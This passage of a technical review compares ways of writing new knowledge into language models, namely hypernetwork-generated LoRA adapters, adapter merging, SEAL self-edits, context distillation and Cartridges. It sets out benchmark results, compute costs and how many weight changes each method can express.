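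How often the adapter fails to replace an old fact depends heavily on the questions. On 500 questions from CounterFact, an older benchmark of false facts, the unboosted adapter replaced the old fact 92.8% of the time. Boosting can also hurt performance. On TruthfulQA, the conflict-aware boost lowered Gemma's score with an unrelated document to 20.2%, and tripling the adapter in every layer cut Gemma's F1 on SQuAD from 70.0 to 47.5.

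Boosted adapters beat a plain prompt on Gemma, but an instruction to trust the document over prior knowledge works better than either. With that instruction, Gemma followed the document in 99.2% of the medium and deep conflicts, compared with 76.9% with the conflict-aware boost. Without any such instruction, Mistral-7B followed the document 98.3% of the time on a smaller sample. But Cheng and colleagues point out that the instruction has to accompany every question that might involve a conflict. They also warn that a stronger override makes it easier for an attacker to plant a falsehood.

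### When the prompt and the adapter disagree

An updated model will often have other text in its prompt, which may contradict both its original knowledge and its adapter. Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested such conflicts with SHINE and Qwen3-8B in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning* (2026). Their benchmark, TRCBench, contains 3,268 facts that Qwen3-8B knows. For each fact, they put a false version in the prompt and wrote a different false version into the adapter.

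The model followed the prompt in 57.1% of cases, the adapter in 27.2% and its original knowledge in 8.8%. The other answers matched none of the three. The model's original answer had an average probability of 0.96 beforehand in cases where the model kept it, 0.89 where it followed the adapter and 0.84 where it followed the prompt. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that strong beliefs are harder to replace.

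Zheng and colleagues swapped the two false statements and repeated the test, in case one was more believable than the other. The totals barely changed. In the cases where the model had first followed the prompt, it did so again 71% of the time, although the prompt now contained the other statement. In the cases where it had first followed the adapter, it did so again 46% of the time, and 40% of the time it kept to the same statement, which was now in the prompt. Location therefore matters more overall, but in the cases where the model had first followed the adapter, content mattered nearly as much. If an old web page in the prompt contradicts a newer fact in the weights, the model will probably follow the old page.

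### Linking a written fact to other facts

Zheng and colleagues' second benchmark, MHRBench, tests whether a model can reason with a written fact. Suppose the model's weights already store the fact that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, and an adapter adds the invented fact that Shakespeare's tailor was called Wamjol. Naming the tailor of the person who wrote *Hamlet* requires both facts. But if the adapter stores only one tailor, the model can give that name without linking the two facts, so a second version of the test adds a parallel chain, such as one about *Faust*, Goethe and another tailor.

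The table shows the percentage of questions for which SHINE gave the final answer. The figures for two chains are averages over questions about either chain.

| First fact | Second fact | One chain: correct | Two chains: correct | Two chains: other chain's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's knowledge | Prompt | 80.1 | 81.3 | 4.8 |
| Prompt | Model's knowledge | 83.0 | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| Model's knowledge | Adapter | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
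| Adapter | Model's knowledge | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.3 | 14.7 | 3.9 |

The model links its own knowledge to the prompt fairly well, but hardly ever links either one to the adapter. When the first fact was in the model's own knowledge and the second in the adapter, the model stopped after the first fact in 95% of cases, answering "Shakespeare" in the example. When the first fact was in the adapter and the second in the prompt, it scored 96.4%, but almost entirely by using the shortcut, since the score fell to 1.7% with two chains.

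With three facts, one from each source, the model answered 22% to 68% of questions correctly, depending on the order. But when Zheng and colleagues added a parallel chain, the model chose the two chains' final answers about equally often, whichever chain the question was about. So these scores don't show that it was linking the facts either.

KID-Bench seems to give a more favourable result. On its 50 questions meant to combine a document with existing knowledge, Doc-to-LoRA scored 68%, against 74% with the document in the prompt. But the model can answer one of the sample questions, what currency Finland uses, without the accompanying document about a Finnish company.

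### Why adding adapters fails

Doc-to-LoRA joins chunks by adding their updates, and separate documents can be combined the same way. Unrelated documents then interfere with each other, as in an additive fast weight matrix, unless each document's keys (the rows of its A matrices) respond only to questions about that document. But in CLIK, swapping A matrices between documents hardly changed the score, so its keys must be nearly interchangeable.

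Derehag tested sums in which only one document held the answer. These are Gemma's F1 scores on SQuAD:

| Number of documents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the texts in the prompt | 87.3 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 84.9 | 82.5 |
| Sum of the adapters | 75.5 | 61.8 | 44.5 | 20.0 | 2.6 |
| Sum divided by √n | 75.5 | 60.4 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 22.9 |

Attention can largely ignore the irrelevant texts, but the summed adapters fail almost completely at 16 documents. Dividing the sum by the square root of the number of documents limits the total size of the update. With 16 documents, it also reduces the adapter for the document with the answer to a quarter of its normal strength.

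Irrelevant adapters begin to do damage early in the network. With eight documents, removing them from every layer gave an F1 of 74.0, while removing them only from layer 8 onwards gave 61.1. With 16 documents, removing them only from layer 8 onwards gave 11.1. A probe identified the relevant document best at around layers 6 to 10, after the other adapters had already affected the computation. Derehag also trained small networks to correct for the irrelevant adapters, but none worked reliably.

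It may be better to combine the texts before writing them into an adapter. Derehag tested this on PersonaMem-v2, a multiple-choice test of what an assistant knows about its user. With relevant excerpts from past conversations in its prompt, the model scored 37.6%. Adding a summary memory raised this only slightly, to 39.0% with the summary as text and 39.1% with the whole summary in one adapter. With a separate adapter for each summary entry, the score fell to 27.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, though dividing by √n brought it back to 38.7%. However, a joint adapter has to be rewritten whenever an entry changes.

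### Generated and trained adapters differ

*Latent Merger* compares generated adapters with ones trained by gradient descent on the same 500 SQuAD passages. A cosine of 1 means two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Adapters | Model | Average size | Average cosine between passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma-2-2b | 30.2 | 0.144 |
| Trained on the passage | Gemma-2-2b | 5.6 | 0.005 |
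| Trained on questions and answers | Gemma-2-2b | 3.5 | 0.014 |
| SHINE | Qwen3-8B | 209.4 | 0.888 |
| Trained on the passage | Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 0.001 |
| Trained on questions and answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 0.025 |

Trained adapters for different passages are almost at right angles to each other, while generated ones cluster in a small region of weight space. The clustering is especially strong in SHINE's adapters, where a single direction accounts for 89% of the total squared size. Much of a generated adapter is therefore the same for every passage. One guess is that this shared part contains a general method for answering questions about a document, which would fit the harm done by the assistant sentence.

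The overlap makes sums grow faster. If n updates all have size s and an average cosine of c, their sum has size

s√(n + n(n − 1)c).

Ten updates at right angles to each other add up to 3.2 times the size of one. The factor is 4.8 at the cosine similarity between Doc-to-LoRA's updates and 9.5 at SHINE's. The sum then consists mostly of repeated copies of the part the updates share. In the *Latent Merger* tests, SHINE's F1 on SQuAD fell from 56.8 with a single adapter to 12.2 with two combined and 0.0 with five. Rescaling the sum of five to normal size raised the score only to 29.1, so size explains only part of the drop.

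### Combining documents before producing weights

Latent Merger combines documents inside the hypernetwork, using the internal representations, or latents, from which it produces an adapter. It averages the documents' latents, and a small transformer adds a correction:

z = m + g · Δ

Here m is the average, Δ is the correction after rescaling to the same size as m, and g is a learned number that starts at 0.1. The hypernetwork's frozen output layers then turn z into a single adapter of the usual rank. The small transformer trains on groups of two to five SQuAD passages. Its target is the output the model would give with the separate adapter for the relevant passage.

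These are the F1 scores on new SQuAD passages. The single-adapter scores were 66.8 for Doc-to-LoRA and 56.8 for SHINE.

| Method | Doc-to-LoRA, 2 | Doc-to-LoRA, 5 | Doc-to-LoRA, 10 | SHINE, 2 | SHINE, 5 | SHINE, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of adapters | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average update, compressed to normal rank | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| Average of latents | 47.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 45.4 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
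| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

Latent Merger does best in every column, but its advantage for Doc-to-LoRA is uncertain. Derehag's plain sum of two adapters kept 82% of the single-document score, while Latent Merger keeps 76%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that Doc-to-LoRA's adapters include a fixed part that is the same for all documents, which Derehag added only once. If the sums in the table count it once per document, they are an unfairly weak baseline. The gains for SHINE are larger and more convincing, and Latent Merger's adapter doesn't grow with the number of documents.

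An adapter's fixed size also limits how much it can hold. With 50 passages, Doc-to-LoRA had an F1 score of 13.0, compared with 10.6 for the model without any passages. SHINE retained more, scoring 21.5 compared with 5.0 without passages. On 300 questions that each needed two documents, the merger trained on SQuAD scored 36%, no better than averaging the latents. Training the merger on a mixture that included such questions raised its score to 42%.

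### A long series of updates

If an assistant stored one document a day, a plain sum of its Doc-to-LoRA adapters would be almost useless after 16 days, by Derehag's figures. Corrections would cause trouble even sooner. If March's price list gives £40 and June's gives £50, the sum contains both prices, and nothing in it marks June's as the newer. Unlike the delta rule, Doc-to-LoRA writes each update without taking the earlier ones into account. Latent Merger also ignores the order of documents, and its tests do not include documents that contradict each other. More training examples would not solve this problem while the combining rule ignores order.

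An operator can avoid summing adapters by keeping them separate and loading only the one a question needs. But this requires a way to find the right adapter, and it doesn't help with questions that need several documents. Keeping the texts and generating a new joint adapter after each change avoids both problems, as long as the texts are short enough for one adapter. Repeated self-edits, which use gradient descent, also cause forgetting, so a long series of updates is difficult whether a network writes the weight changes directly or gradient descent produces them.

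The training data is a more likely cause of the other failures. Doc-to-LoRA's training included no questions unrelated to the document, and its objective did not treat corrections specially. The joined adapters it trained on came from chunks of the same short text, so it was not trained to keep unrelated documents apart. Training on mixtures of documents might teach a hypernetwork to write keys that respond only to questions about their own document. Derehag's experiments with corrective networks could not test this, because the hypernetwork stayed frozen while those networks trained.

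## Is writing weights faster than training on self-generated data, and is it as accurate?

A trained hypernetwork can update a model about a hundred to several thousand times faster than training on self-generated data. Which method is more accurate depends mainly on how much training each document gets. Doc-to-LoRA usually beats context distillation when distillation trains on at most 100 generated questions, but distillation improves with more questions and more time. The hypernetwork also has to be trained first, and Doc-to-LoRA's meta-training took about as much GPU time as 50,000 of the shortest distillation runs.

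### How SEAL learns to write its own training data

SEAL is the best-known system that trains a model on data the model generates itself. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B a Wikipedia passage from SQuAD and asked it to list the passage's implications, a list they call the self-edit. They then trained a LoRA adapter on the list and the passage, and had the updated model answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

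Reinforcement learning teaches the model which self-edits work. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages.
2. Each self-edit updates three separate copies of the model, which makes 750 training runs.
3. For each passage, SEAL keeps the self-edit whose copies answer the most questions correctly.
4. The model trains on those 50 self-edits, so that it writes more like them.

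Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds. They had also tried GRPO and another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, but found the training unstable.

In Doc-to-LoRA's meta-training, the gradient gives the direction in which to change every number in the adapter. SEAL's training signal is only which of five self-edits did best, and getting it requires fine-tuning and testing a model on each one. Each fine-tune and test takes 30 to 45 seconds, and one round of training took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. Still, two rounds add up to only about 24 GPU-hours, a small fraction of what Doc-to-LoRA's meta-training needed.

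The table shows the percentage of 974 questions that the model answered correctly without the passages. In the last column, one training run covered all 200 passages.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the original model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
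| The passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely improves the model's answers to questions. Adding implications raises the score by 6.2 points, and reinforcement learning adds another 7.3. In the first column, SEAL leads GPT-4.1's data by only about seven questions, which is effectively a tie but still a good result for a much smaller model. With 200 passages together, SEAL leads by 4.4 points, although its reinforcement learning used only one passage at a time.

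SEAL's other experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a model sees a few example grids and must work out the rule that transforms them. Here the self-edit is a list of settings instead of text. Llama-3.2-1B chooses how to make extra training examples, such as by rotating or flipping the grids, and sets the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. After reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct solution, compared with eight (20%) before reinforcement learning. The model solved none of the puzzles without an update.

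Those eight puzzles are not a fair sample of ARC, because Zweiger and colleagues chose puzzles the model could solve with a known, human-designed configuration. That configuration therefore scored 100%. It was also the same for every puzzle, so SEAL could have done well by learning one good group of settings without adapting them to each puzzle.

### Forgetting and the quality of self-written data

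When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to update a model on eight passages in turn, the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it never collapsed completely. SEAL's reward depends only on the current passage, so it doesn't favour self-edits that protect older knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising lost accuracy on earlier tasks.

The wording of the training data may also affect forgetting. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight model on 23 mathematics datasets and measured how much each shifted the model's output probabilities. Larger shifts went with more forgetting on other tasks (rank correlation −0.85). In a second experiment, which used the same questions but varied the solutions, the model learned more and forgot less when trained on its own correct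 solutions than on those of a stronger model.

This is an argument for self-generated data, but small models often write it badly. When Koh and colleagues had small models rewrite worked examples in their own words, only about 60% of the rewrites had the right answer, and 8.2% left out the reasoning. They instead had a slightly larger model from the same family do the rewriting, and discarded wrong answers. Averaged over three model sizes and four sets of tasks, this raised accuracy on the new tasks to 56.4%, compared with 52.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 44.1% for a method that relies on the small model's own rewriting. The average on older abilities fell from 42.8% to about 41.7%, compared with 40.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The tasks tested skills such as answering chemistry questions and using tools, so the results may not apply to storing documents.

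### Letting the model choose the kind of self-edit

In SEAL's SQuAD experiment, people decided that the self-edit should be a list of implications. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let Qwen3-8B write this instruction itself, along with the training settings. In one version, the model also saw an archive with the two best and two worst instructions so far. These are the percentages of correct answers on 200 new passages, with a margin of error of about three points for most entries:

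| Rounds of training | "Implications" (human) | "Rewrite" (human) | Model's own instruction | Own instruction, with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 26.3 | 46.9 | 27.9 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 36.5 |

The best result came from a human-written instruction to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, before any reinforcement learning. Each round of reinforcement learning made the result worse. Cheong and colleagues noticed that the rewrites became shorter over the rounds, perhaps because shorter rewrites contain fewer mistakes, though they also contain fewer facts.

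The archive helped, but it started with human-written instructions from SEAL, and the model's later instructions mostly blended the two best. The initial 4.4% came from a learning rate so high that it severely damaged the updated model. Without the archive, the model settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, which are a poor way to store facts. The model soon stopped exploring in both versions. With the archive, the five instructions it proposed were almost identical by the last two rounds.

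These results don't directly contradict SEAL's, because Cheong and colleagues left the original passage out of the training data, used a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and kept two self-edits per passage instead of one. But the results do show that SEAL's gains depend on the set-up, and that a good instruction can matter more than reinforcement learning.

### Doc-to-LoRA against context distillation

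Charakorn and colleagues made the closest comparison between the two methods. They used each to produce a rank-8 adapter for the same matrices of Gemma-2-2b. The table gives each method's score as a percentage of the model's score with the text in the prompt, and the time to make one adapter on an H200 GPU.

| Benchmark | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation on generated questions | Distillation on the test question |
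|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (100 samples) | 86.6% in 0.09 s | 65.0% in 631 s (100 questions) | 98.8% in 8.8 s |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 85.7% in 0.21 s | 74.5% in 465 s (25 questions) | 90.1% in 40 s |
| MultiFieldQA | 48.1% in 0.20 s | 52.8% in 431 s (25 questions) | 104.1% in 42 s |
| QASPER | 53.4% in 0.18 s | 48.0% in 410 s (25 questions) | 94.5% in 41 s |

Doc-to-LoRA scores higher than distillation on three of the four benchmarks and is roughly 2,000 to 7,000 times as fast. On MultiFieldQA, distillation scores higher when it uses 25 questions, but only 41.9% when it uses five.

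In the last column, the adapter trains on the same question it will have to answer, so the method isn't practical. But the result shows that a rank-8 adapter trained by gradient descent can store the answer to a known question almost perfectly. Ordinary distillation does worse because the test questions aren't known during training, and a few generated questions cover only part of a document. Doc-to-LoRA trained on millions of texts with about ten questions each, and probably learned from them what people tend to ask.

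Distillation improves slowly with more questions. On the SQuAD sample, it scored 50.6% with 20 questions, 60.1% with 50 and 65.0% with 100, and each question added about six seconds. If each further doubling of the number of questions added 4.9 points, distillation would need about 2,100 questions and 3.7 hours per passage to match Doc-to-LoRA. This is a rough extrapolation, but Charakorn and colleagues also expect that distillation would probably outperform Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands of questions.

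The size of Doc-to-LoRA's lead is uncertain even at small budgets. In another of Charakorn and colleagues' SQuAD experiments, distillation with 20 questions scored 68.9% and Doc-to-LoRA scored 81.4%, a gap of 12.5 points. On the 100-sample subset, the gap is 36 points. Sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the 65.0% in the table may not be typical of distillation.

Distillation also needs more memory, because it backpropagates through many questions at once. It used 39 to 79 GB on the three long-document benchmarks. Doc-to-LoRA used 12 to 31 GB when it wrote all the layers together, and under 5 GB when it wrote them one at a time. Writing them one at a time took about half a second.

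### What happens with a larger training budget?

*SHINE*, from a second team, reports a similar comparison on passages with 15 questions each. SHINE's hypernetwork wrote an adapter in 0.3 seconds, and Qwen3-8B then scored 55.6 F1. Fine-tuning on five practice conversations per passage took 29.3 seconds and gave a score of 33.0. Putting the passage in the prompt gave 69.4. Half a minute is also a short training time, so this test doesn't show how well fine-tuning would do with more.

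*SHINE* also compares its hypernetwork with SEAL on SQuAD, at 63.6 against 58.2, but this is weak evidence about which is better. The 63.6 is an F1 score for Qwen3-8B with a separate adapter for each passage. The 58.2 is for full fine-tuning of a different model on 200 passages together, and SEAL's experiments measure the share of answers that a language model judges correct. SEAL's 58.2 is also 14 points higher than the 43.8% that Zweiger and colleagues report for SEAL with LoRA, but close to the 59.4 for GPT-4.1's data in the same full fine-tuning results. The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA may therefore matter more than which model writes the data.

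*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) presents a much stronger method of training on self-generated data, which uses far more compute on each collection of text. The model holds conversations with itself about chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens, and five kinds of opening prompt produce a mixture of questions, summaries and other tasks. Gradient descent then trains a small store of keys and values so that the model responds as it would with the chunk in its prompt. This is context distillation, but it produces a compressed prompt cache and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

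On texts of 100,000 tokens or more, cartridges matched the quality of the full prompt with 38.6 times less memory on average. In one test, a model translates from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a 484,000-token textbook, which is far more than Llama-8B can accept in its prompt. A cartridge made from the whole book did as well as a 60,000-token selection that people had made for the task. It also beat a prompt with the first 130,000 tokens of the book by 11 points on chrF, which scores a translation by the short strings of characters it shares with a reference translation.

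A cartridge trained on the raw text could repeat it almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of questions, much like SEAL's model after training on the passage alone. On the Kalamang test, using five kinds of opening prompt instead of one raised the score from 24.1 to 32.0. Training on the full probabilities instead of just the next token raised it from 24.9 to 33.5. Scores also rose steadily with longer training.

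Part of the advantage comes from storing the text as a cache. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with the same method, adapters of about 0.6 GB scored 4.5 points lower than the cache on the translation test. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB. With caches of similar sizes, it fell only to 54.3%.

Gradient descent on self-generated data can match the accuracy of reading the text in context, but no document hypernetwork has done so on long texts. Training a cartridge of that quality takes about 30 minutes on eight H100s, or four GPU-hours. Charakorn and colleagues cite Cartridges but didn't use it as a baseline, and both direct comparisons of hypernetworks with training come from teams testing their own hypernetwork. An independent comparison using several amounts of compute would be more informative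 than either.

### How many documents repay the meta-training?

The times per document leave out Doc-to-LoRA's five-day meta-training, which used 960 GPU-hours. The number of documents needed to recover that cost, N, is the meta-training time divided by the time saved per document. Round the 960 up to 1,000 GPU-hours, which is 3.6 million seconds. On 2WikiMultihopQA, distillation with five questions takes 72.5 seconds and Doc-to-LoRA 0.2, so each document saves about 72 seconds:

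N = 3,600,000 / 72 = 50,000 documents.

The answer changes a lot with the alternative:

| Alternative to Doc-to-LoRA | GPU time per text | Texts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, 5 questions (2WikiMultihopQA) | 73 s | 50,000 |
| Distillation, 25 questions (2WikiMultihopQA) | 465 s | 7,700 |
| Distillation, 100 questions (SQuAD) | 631 s | 5,700 |
| Cartridges | 4 hours | 250 |

These figures compare only compute, but the methods also differ in accuracy. Doc-to-LoRA is more accurate in the first three rows, so the figures understate its value there. In the last row it is less accurate, so the figures overstate its value. Doc-to-LoRA can't replace a cartridge if the user needs the accuracy of reading the texts, however many there are.

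The 960 GPU-hours probably don't include the GPU time spent preparing the data. Language models had to generate questions for most of the 3.2 million training texts and answers for nearly all of them. Even one GPU-second per text would add almost 900 GPU-hours and nearly double the break-even point. Better hypernetworks can need far more compute. CLIK needed 39,100 GPU-hours, so at 72 seconds saved per document, it would have to process almost two million documents to break even.

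Someone who downloads a trained hypernetwork does not have to do this training. vSFT, for example, started from Doc-to-LoRA's published weights. The savings then begin with the first document, if the hypernetwork was made for the user's model.

### When the target model changes

Doc-to-LoRA needs new meta-training for every new target model. An operator who changes models every six months would have to store about 275 documents a day to reach 50,000 per model. A company that stores a few reports a week would never store enough to make up for the meta-training.

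Context distillation has no hypernetwork to retrain, but each old adapter also fits only one model. Suppose an operator has stored 10,000 documents as adapters and switches to a similar model. Distilling them all again takes about 200 GPU-hours with five questions per document, or about 1,300 with 25. A retrained hypernetwork could rewrite the whole collection in 35 minutes, but retraining it takes 960 GPU-hours. The hypernetwork therefore takes less compute than distilling with 25 questions per document, but more than distilling with five.

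Reusing part of a hypernetwork reduces the compute needed to switch to a new target model. In *Internalizer*, at most about a tenth of the hypernetwork's parameters are specific to one target model, and the rest were first trained on five small models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Moving the hypernetwork to DeepSeek v4 Flash took another three days on 64 H200s, or about 4,600 GPU-hours. In a smaller test with 64-token documents, DeepSeek predicted over 90% of a document's tokens with the transferred hypernetwork, compared with under 75% with one trained from scratch for the same number of steps. Gradient descent on each document also takes more compute with a larger model, so the break-even number of documents doesn't have to rise with model size.

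Longer documents may also require more training. At 8,192 tokens, twice the length of the longest training documents in *Internalizer*, the adapters were at most about three points better than the unmodified model at predicting the text. At 16,384 tokens, their accuracy fell to between 22% and 25%, while the unmodified model scored 59% or more.

### Is either better than keeping the text in the prompt?

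For a single question, neither method saves time over putting the document in the prompt. Doc-to-LoRA first runs the whole document through the target model, as prompting does. Any saving starts with the second question, but prompt caching also avoids processing the document again, so the adapter's remaining advantage is that it doesn't need a long cache.

This advantage is small for short texts. In SHINE's test, generating the answers took 11.0 seconds with the adapter and 14.2 seconds with the passage in the prompt, but F1 was 14 points lower with the adapter.

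Keeping a long text in the prompt takes more memory. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Gemma needed about 1 GB of extra memory to answer with the document in its prompt, and under 100 MB with an adapter instead. But Doc-to-LoRA briefly used 11.5 GB to write that adapter, or 3.8 GB when it wrote it layer by layer, so a device with little memory might be able to run Gemma with the document in the prompt but not to write the adapter.

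Memory use matters most for a service that answers many people at once, because every document needs its own cache. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that the cache for one 128,000-token prompt takes up 84 GB for a 70-billion-weight Llama model. On a single H100, the maximum throughput of Llama-8B falls by a factor of 77 as prompts grow from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. Cartridges that match the quality of the full prompt raise throughput about 26-fold. Four GPU-hours of training can be worthwhile for a codebase or a set of medical records that people consult all day, and the training can run at night, when GPUs would otherwise be idle. If a document changes every hour, its cartridge would be out of date soon after it was ready. A hypernetwork could keep up with the changes, but on long documents its answers would be much less accurate than answers given with the document in the prompt.

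## Which weight changes can each method express?

Gradient descent on a LoRA adapter can in principle produce any weight update up to the adapter's rank. Text-to-LoRA writes adapters in the same format but can produce only a tiny fraction of these updates, and a Transformer² mixture can produce even fewer. This restriction has done little visible harm in tests so far. A generator can give a model facts it never had, but there is no clear evidence that one can teach a skill missing from both the model and the meta-training.

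### Form, reach and training

Three things limit how a method can change a model's weights. The first is the form of the update, which covers which matrices change, at what rank, and with how many free parameters. The second is the trained generator's reach, which is the set of updates it can output across all possible inputs. The third is meta-training, which determines which of those updates the generator produces for a particular description or document, and whether they work well.

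vSFT is a case where training was the limit. Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork was almost useless for steering agents until Wen and colleagues trained it further, without changing its design.

An update's rank is separate from the number of values a method can set. Sun and colleagues argue that singular value fine-tuning (SVF) "technically provides more information" than a low-rank method because it can change a matrix at full rank, but a full-rank method can still set fewer values. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, SVF sets 4,096 numbers and rank-8 LoRA sets 65,536. SVF's update can have the higher rank, but it can't connect an input direction to a new output direction.

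*Zhyper* describes Text-to-LoRA as able to produce any adapter of its rank, subject to the hypernetwork's capacity, but that limit excludes almost all of these adapters.

### Counting dimensions

Text-to-LoRA's embedding model turns a task description into 1,024 numbers. The labels for layers and matrices are the same for every task, so these 1,024 numbers are the only input to the hypernetwork that varies between tasks. The hypernetwork outputs an adapter of 3.4 million numbers.

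If the embedding changes by a small vector δ, the adapter changes by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives, with 3.4 million rows and 1,024 columns. J has rank at most 1,024, so the adapter can move in at most 1,024 independent directions. All the adapters that Text-to-LoRA can write therefore form a family of at most 1,024 dimensions. This family can be curved, but it can't fill the 3.4-million-dimensional space of possible adapters.

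The limit is tighter for a single matrix. According to *Zhyper*, raising the rank from 16 to 32 increases the largest version of Text-to-LoRA from 110.06 to 219.32 million parameters. That is 513 parameters for each of the 212,992 extra outputs, which fits a last hidden layer of 512 units plus one bias. All 32 layers of the target model share the same linear output layer, so every query-matrix adapter this version can write, for any layer and description, must lie in one flat 512-dimensional slice of a 65,536-dimensional space.

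The table compares methods that change the query and value matrices of a 32-layer model like Mistral-7B or Llama3-8B. The last column gives the largest possible dimension of the family of weight changes each method can produce.

| Method | Highest rank of a query update | Numbers in the update | Dimensions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a rank-8 adapter | 8 | 3,407,872 | 3,403,776 |
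| Training all SVF multipliers | 4,096 | 163,840 | 163,840 |
| Text-to-LoRA, rank 8 | 8 | 3,407,872 | 1,024 |
| Zhyper, rank 8 | 8 | 3,407,872 | 512 |
| Transformer², three vectors mixed separately in each layer | 4,096 | 163,840 | 96 |
| Transformer², three vectors mixed once | 4,096 | 163,840 | 3 |
| One shared adapter for all tasks | 8 | 3,407,872 | 0 |

So the Transformer² mixture produces weight changes of the highest rank, but they come from the smallest family of any method whose changes can vary. That family has three dimensions, one for each coefficient, or two if the coefficients must add up to one.

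A small family of updates can still contain the right ones, because training determines which updates the family contains. Any 479 adapters fit in a flat space of 478 dimensions, so the size of the description embedding alone would not stop Text-to-LoRA from matching the ideal adapter for each of its 479 training tasks. The 512-unit layer is more restrictive because it has to handle 479 tasks in 32 layers.

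*Zhyper* tests a much smaller family directly. Its hypernetwork writes only a short list z for each matrix, and the update is

ΔW = B diag(z) A

where all tasks share the same trained A and B. This resembles SVF, except that training also chooses the directions. At rank 8, z has eight numbers per matrix, or 512 for the whole adapter. Zhyper averaged 65.9% on ten benchmarks, compared with 66.4% for a rank-16 Text-to-LoRA and 65.4% for one shared adapter, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant. These benchmarks can't separate a family of 1,024 dimensions from one of 512, or even from a single fixed adapter, so they are a poor test of whether reach matters.

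A second version of Zhyper replaces diag(z) with a full r × r matrix. *Zhyper* states that this version can approximate any LoRA adapter if A and B have full rank, but doing so would require choosing A and B separately for each task. When tasks share A and B, the hypernetwork controls only 64 numbers per matrix at rank 8. Using the full matrix instead of diag(z) did not improve the average score.

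A small family of weight changes may be enough for closely related tasks. *Adapters as Data* (2026) studies a sample from about 65,000 adapters for an image generator, each trained to reproduce one synthetic face. Earlier work found that these adapters lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that simple linear coordinates on it are enough to create and edit faces. But faces vary in similar ways, and there is no reason to expect adapters for chemistry, poetry and tax law to lie near such a surface.

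### Generators that read whole documents

Document hypernetworks have a much larger input. Gemma-2-2b represents each token with 2,304 numbers per layer, so even a single layer's representation of about 1,040 tokens contains as many numbers as Doc-to-LoRA's adapter, which has 2.4 million. For longer documents, input length is no longer the limit, but the hypernetwork still compresses the whole document into 208 internal vectors, one for each unit of rank in each layer.

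In SHINE, the activations of the memory tokens hold exactly as many numbers as the adapter, so counting dimensions gives no useful limit. The close resemblance between its adapters, which have an average cosine of 0.888 in *Latent Merger*, must therefore come from training or from finer details of the design. It also hides a lot of variation. If all the adapters have about the same size, 209, the part that differs between passages has a size of about

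209 × √(1 − 0.888) ≈ 70

which is eight times the size of a whole adapter trained on a passage by gradient descent. So SHINE still changes the weights a great deal from one document to the next.

Generative Adapter adds up the tokens' contributions, and *SHINE* argues that this limits what it can express because the contributions can't exchange information. Its generator is also large, with about 4 × 1,024 × (d_in + d_out) weights for each matrix it writes. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 17 million weights, that is 34 million. A generator that covered every matrix would be about as big as the language model, so Generative Adapter writes only one matrix per layer.

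### What gradient descent can reach

Gradient descent on a LoRA adapter adjusts each entry of B and A separately, so no narrow layer restricts the result. Different pairs of B and A can have the same product, but at rank 8 this removes only r² = 64 dimensions per matrix, or 4,096 in total out of 3.4 million. Han and colleagues describe other cases where different weights give exactly the same function, such as swapping two neurons along with their connections, but these swaps only produce separate equivalent points and don't reduce the number of dimensions. More importantly, many different updates probably have nearly the same effect on a model's answers, so the raw count is only a rough guide.

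In practice, the data and the optimiser decide where training ends up. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters on 15 recent machine-learning papers and asked 450 questions about them. A language model graded the answers against a rubric. These are the average scores:

| Training text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.19 | 4.59 |
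| Questions and answers | 5.89 | 5.41 |
| Summaries, questions and answers | 6.38 | 5.66 |
| Original, summaries, rewrites, questions and answers | 6.82 | 5.61 |

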